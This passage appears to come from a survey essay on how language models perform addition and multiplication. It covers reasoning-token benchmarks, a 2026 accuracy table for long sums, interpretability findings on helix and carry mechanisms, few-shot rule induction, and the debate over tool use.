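A model that reasons before it answers writes its own scratchpad, much as the small transformers did, but nobody prescribes the format. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. With little or no reasoning, models did well on addition, but on multiplication none got more than 60% of the leading digits right before its first error, by a measure based on relative error. Long reasoning improved the results greatly but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the commercial ones used them anyway.

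Ni tested Gemini 3 with minimal and high reasoning on a mixed set of number tasks. High reasoning raised accuracy on longer inputs from 63.4% to 85.0% but lowered it on shorter ones from 92.5% to 86.4%, so extra reasoning can also introduce mistakes. High reasoning used 21 times as many tokens as minimal reasoning.

Language models did much better in the newest test. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten models on 31 October 2026, giving each 20 sums or products at each of several lengths. All but the smallest model ran with reasoning switched on and could write up to 32,768 tokens. The table shows how many of the 20 answers six of the models got exactly right.

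| Model | 10-digit sums | 30-digit sums | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

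The top three models made no mistakes at 100 digits, so the survey's claim that accuracy drastically decreases at that length does not apply to them. At 1,000 digits, getting 19 of 20 sums right corresponds to about one error in 20,000 columns if errors are independent, but 20 sums are too few to measure such a rate well.

The low scores on long sums are partly due to the token limit. At 1,000 digits, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of tokens in 17 of its 18 failures, and Gemini 4 Argon in 8 of its 11. But whenever GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made a mistake, they had finished their answer well within the limit. Their wrong answers looked just like correct ones and had between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

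Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in the test, solved 23 of the 220 problems without reasoning but only 3 with it. With reasoning, it ran out of tokens before finishing the other 217.

An informal test also suggests fast progress in multiplication. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) reports in a June 2026 update that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 multiplied numbers of up to nine digits correctly in all 35 attempts. In May 2025, no model had solved the nine-digit problem. However, JavaScript had incorrectly rounded the 2025 answer key for that problem, so the test would have marked a correct answer wrong.

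### A small model that checks out at every length

Mohsenvand also used Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had failed on every 10-digit sum, in a system that added all twenty pairs of 1,000-digit numbers correctly. The system lays the numbers out in columns. At each step, the model receives a picture of one column, with the carry and the two digits, and gives the column's total. An ordinary program writes down the total and moves to the next column.

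Addition has only 242 such pictures, including those with blanks. After extra training, the model handled all of them correctly, and since it sees nothing else, its steps must be right in a sum of any length. Cai and colleagues made the same kind of argument for their recursive network. As in Patriota's system, the network learns the column table, and a program written by a person repeats the steps.

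Mohsenvand proves that no such check is possible for written reasoning in general, because the network can read all the earlier steps when it writes each new one. For any finite set of tests, there is a network that passes them all but fails on a longer problem. Testing GPT-6.1 Sol on more sums could therefore never rule out that it is such a network, though the proof doesn't show that it is one.

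### Running a program

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code. It usually wrote a few lines of Python, which adds whole numbers of any practical length exactly. It was the only system in their test whose accuracy did not drop significantly as the numbers got longer. It still made some mistakes, either because it didn't run any code or because it copied the result incorrectly.

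So with code, the remaining difficulty is recognising that a calculation is needed, stating it correctly and reporting the answer. Mohsenvand measured the first two after training Qwen3.5-0.8B to call the column system during conversations. On new problems, the model made the call in 98.9% of the cases that needed one, but it wrote down the right calculation for only 92.8% of word problems. The training also lowered the model's score on another set of school word problems by 5.8 percentage points.

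### What happens inside the network

Researchers can examine the internals of the smaller models to see how they add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

They found that the models store a number *a* roughly as a point on a helix, which combines its size with its position on several circles:

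a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each circle works like a clock face with *T* hours. The one with *T* = 10 gives the last digit, and the one with *T* = 2 shows whether the number is even or odd. Adding 36 and 59 on the ten-hour face means starting at 6 and moving forward 9 hours, which leads to 5. On the hundred-hour face, starting at 36 and moving forward 59 hours leads to 95.

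In GPT-J, the calculation runs through the 28 layers in order:

1. The model turns each of the two numbers into a helix.
2. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last position in the row.
3. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum.
4. Layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into an answer.

To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used *activation patching*. They ran the model on one sum and saved its internal state at the first number. They then ran it on a sum with a different first number, replaced the state there with the saved one, and measured how much the score of the first sum's answer rose. The score rose by 8.34 with the saved state and by 7.21 with a helix fitted to that state, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of values and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. The helix therefore captures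 most of what the model needs for addition. It did worse than the statistical summary on some other tasks, including division.

This method of adding needs no carries. Kreitner and colleagues show that when circles represent numbers, addition reduces to a simple operation on each circle separately, but multiplication cannot be simplified this way. That may be part of the reason why multiplication is so much harder for models to do at once.

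The mistakes in multiplication also point to circles. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B wrote a wrong digit in the tens column, it had the same parity (even or odd) as the correct digit 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. The model's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. It seemed to keep track of the answer's rough size and the digit's parity, but to lose the exact digit. Models from the Llama and Gemma families did not show the parity pattern, so it isn't a general feature of language models.

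Anthropic's researchers found a similar split in one of their Claude models. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum, while another computes the last digit. In a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ht0324 describes a unit in the second path that becomes active when the numbers end in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, knowing that the sum is in the nineties and ends in 5 is enough to give 95. The researchers, as quoted by Dalton, describe this as "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program".

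In a 2025 paper, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Llama models and called this a "bag of heuristics". According to Bie and colleagues' summary, a sum activates several independent mechanisms, each flawed, that together usually produce the right answer.

### How models handle carries

In longer sums, the carry into a column has to come from somewhere. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models work it out as a continuous quantity and then round it down. Bolton and colleagues give the formula, which for any column comes to

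carry value = (total of next column to the right) / 10 + (total of the one after) / 100 + …

In 2346 + 3656, the columns to the right of the thousands add up to 9, 9 and 12. The carry value for the thousands is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.012 = 1.002, which rounds down to a carry of 1. In 2341 + 3656, the last column adds up to 7, so the value is 0.997 and the carry is 0. A small disturbance inside the network can push either value across 1. Each extra column that adds up to 9 brings the two values ten times closer, so long carry chains are inherently hard for this method. In ten-digit sums, errors did cluster where the carry value was close to a whole number. Bolton and colleagues tried the same explanation on multiplication, where it fitted the errors worse than a flat line.

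*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that the models it studied use a cruder rule. They determine each carry from only the next column to the right, and they fail when the digits there add up to 9. The rule that would explain the Neural GPU's failures is similar but covers six columns. Nearly nine in ten random 20-digit sums contain at least one column whose digits add up to 9, so a model limited to the one-column rule would often be unable to determine a carry.

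### Is any of this the column method?

A model that answers at once does not appear to work through the columns from right to left with an exact carry. It has to write the leftmost digit first, and the mechanisms researchers have found involve estimating, using clock-like representations of numbers and looking a short way ahead. Some elements do resemble columns, as Bolton and colleagues cite work showing that language models use separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, even when a whole three-digit number is a single token. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on multiplication. The smaller models did better on products that are common in ordinary text, while the larger ones had more trouble with carries and more often missed by an exact multiple of 10, as people do when they make mistakes in long multiplication.

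Most of these interpretability studies used models with a few billion weights and sums of two or three digits, so they don't show how GPT-6.1 Sol adds 1,000-digit numbers. For sums that long, the model may do much of the procedure in its written reasoning, which can follow the column method regardless of how the network computes each step. But models don't always choose the column method. When *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared several written methods for multiplication, the models favoured splitting a number into easier parts. sanand0 saw one model rewrite 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766.

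Yang Yan and three colleagues asked in a 2025 paper whether language models "truly grasp addition". According to the summary of such tests in *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), models that added ordinary numbers well did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, and sometimes gave different answers to A + B and B + A. The differing answers are hard to reconcile with a reliable column method, in which the order of the numbers makes no difference. The poor results with symbols are weaker evidence against such a method, because the model also has to translate every symbol and could fail at that even if it can add.

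There is no prominent direct reply to the paper. The results from October 2026 address part of it, since a model that gets 60 out of 60 sums of up to 100 digits right is very unlikely to be relying on remembered answers. But all of those sums used ordinary digits, so they don't show whether the newest models could add with unfamiliar ones.

### Rules from a few examples

Language models can also learn from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Showing a model a single sum and then testing it on longer sums would reveal little about this ability, because its training already covered addition. A useful test needs a rule that the model can't simply recognise from its training.

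Benterki and colleagues, whose system pairs a language model with Prolog, came close to this when they tested it with meaningless predicate names. The models still solved every task but needed 1.36 to 1.67 times as many rounds of proposing and testing, so familiar names sped up the search but weren't essential. This was not one-shot learning, however, because the models received feedback from Prolog on what was wrong after each failed attempt.

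Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, compared language models with people in four experiments on learning logical rules from examples. The language models matched people's answers at least as well as a symbolic model designed for the purpose, which weighs possible rules by their probability. Matching people includes making similar mistakes, so this result does not show that language models always find the right rule.

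Small models can do much worse. Mohsenvand gave Qwen3.5-0.8B eight solved column pictures and asked it to solve another that used the same operation. Even when the model could see the correct earlier parts of each answer, it got only 158 of 2,380 answers completely right. The model had solved 15 of 20 two-digit multiplications in ordinary text, so weak basic arithmetic probably doesn't explain all of the failures. It apparently could not work out from eight examples what the pictures required. An older study, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), gave Gemma-2-2b solved sums of the same length before each new one and found that using more than two made little difference.

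### Pretraining as background knowledge

If a language model learns a rule from three examples, it may do so largely because of its pretraining, just as MetagolDF succeeded largely because of the primitives in its library. Pretraining and the library both give the learner operations and preferences before it sees the task. When a model writes "a + b" in Python, it uses an operation that works on numbers of any length, like a definition of addition that an ILP user could supply.

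The main difference is that an ILP user can list the background knowledge and remove items to test their effect, as Lin and colleagues did. Nobody can remove everything about addition from a pretrained model and leave the rest intact. Replacing names with meaningless labels is a partial substitute, since it makes the knowledge harder to find but doesn't delete it.

*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) avoids this problem by controlling the pretraining. Its network trains on millions of artificial logical formulas and then proposes rules for new tasks. The formulas contain no facts about families or numbers, so the network learns which conditions are likely to belong in a rule, which is closer to an inductive bias than to stored knowledge. The rules are lists of alternatives, each combining several conditions, and have no recursion, so they could describe one column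 of a sum but could not repeat that step for numbers of any length.

### Does running a program count?

If a language model adds two 1,000-digit numbers by running Python, one can say that the system has passed the test or that Python, not the network, did the addition. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of purely neural systems, argues for "different tools for different jobs". Marcus considers language models efficient at recognising patterns where the result need not be perfect, and says a good hybrid picks the right tool for everything else. Marcus also cites a comparison in which a hybrid system used nearly a hundred times less energy. The practical argument is strong for exact sums, because Python gives the right answer almost immediately, while a model may write thousands of words and still get a digit wrong.

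Kreitner and colleagues object to both tools and long reasoning, which they call "crutches". A model that relies on a calculator has to identify each calculation, write it out and wait for the result, and it can't use the intermediate numbers during its own computation. They would rather build exact arithmetic into the network, with a single token that contains the binary form of a whole number. Small models trained this way did basic arithmetic almost perfectly. But a token with a fixed number of bits can't hold every digit of a 100-digit number, so the method doesn't solve the problem of adding ever longer numbers.

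Bie and colleagues accept that tools could probably fix addition, but their broader objection is that addition is only a convenient place to look for weaknesses. A model that fails at something so simple may also fail in ways that nobody has thought to check, and developers can't supply a tool for a problem they don't know about.

If a language model writes "a + b" and runs it, Python does all the adding, and the test shows only that the model can recognise when to use Python. If the model writes the column method itself, with a table of digits and a loop, it has produced the whole procedure and Python only carries it out. This is a fair approach, because ILP systems also find a program that Prolog then runs. The comparison with ILP would be closer still if the model had to work out the procedure from a few sums in unfamiliar digits, without a built-in "+", and researchers then ran its program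 on the equivalent of 999…9 + 1.
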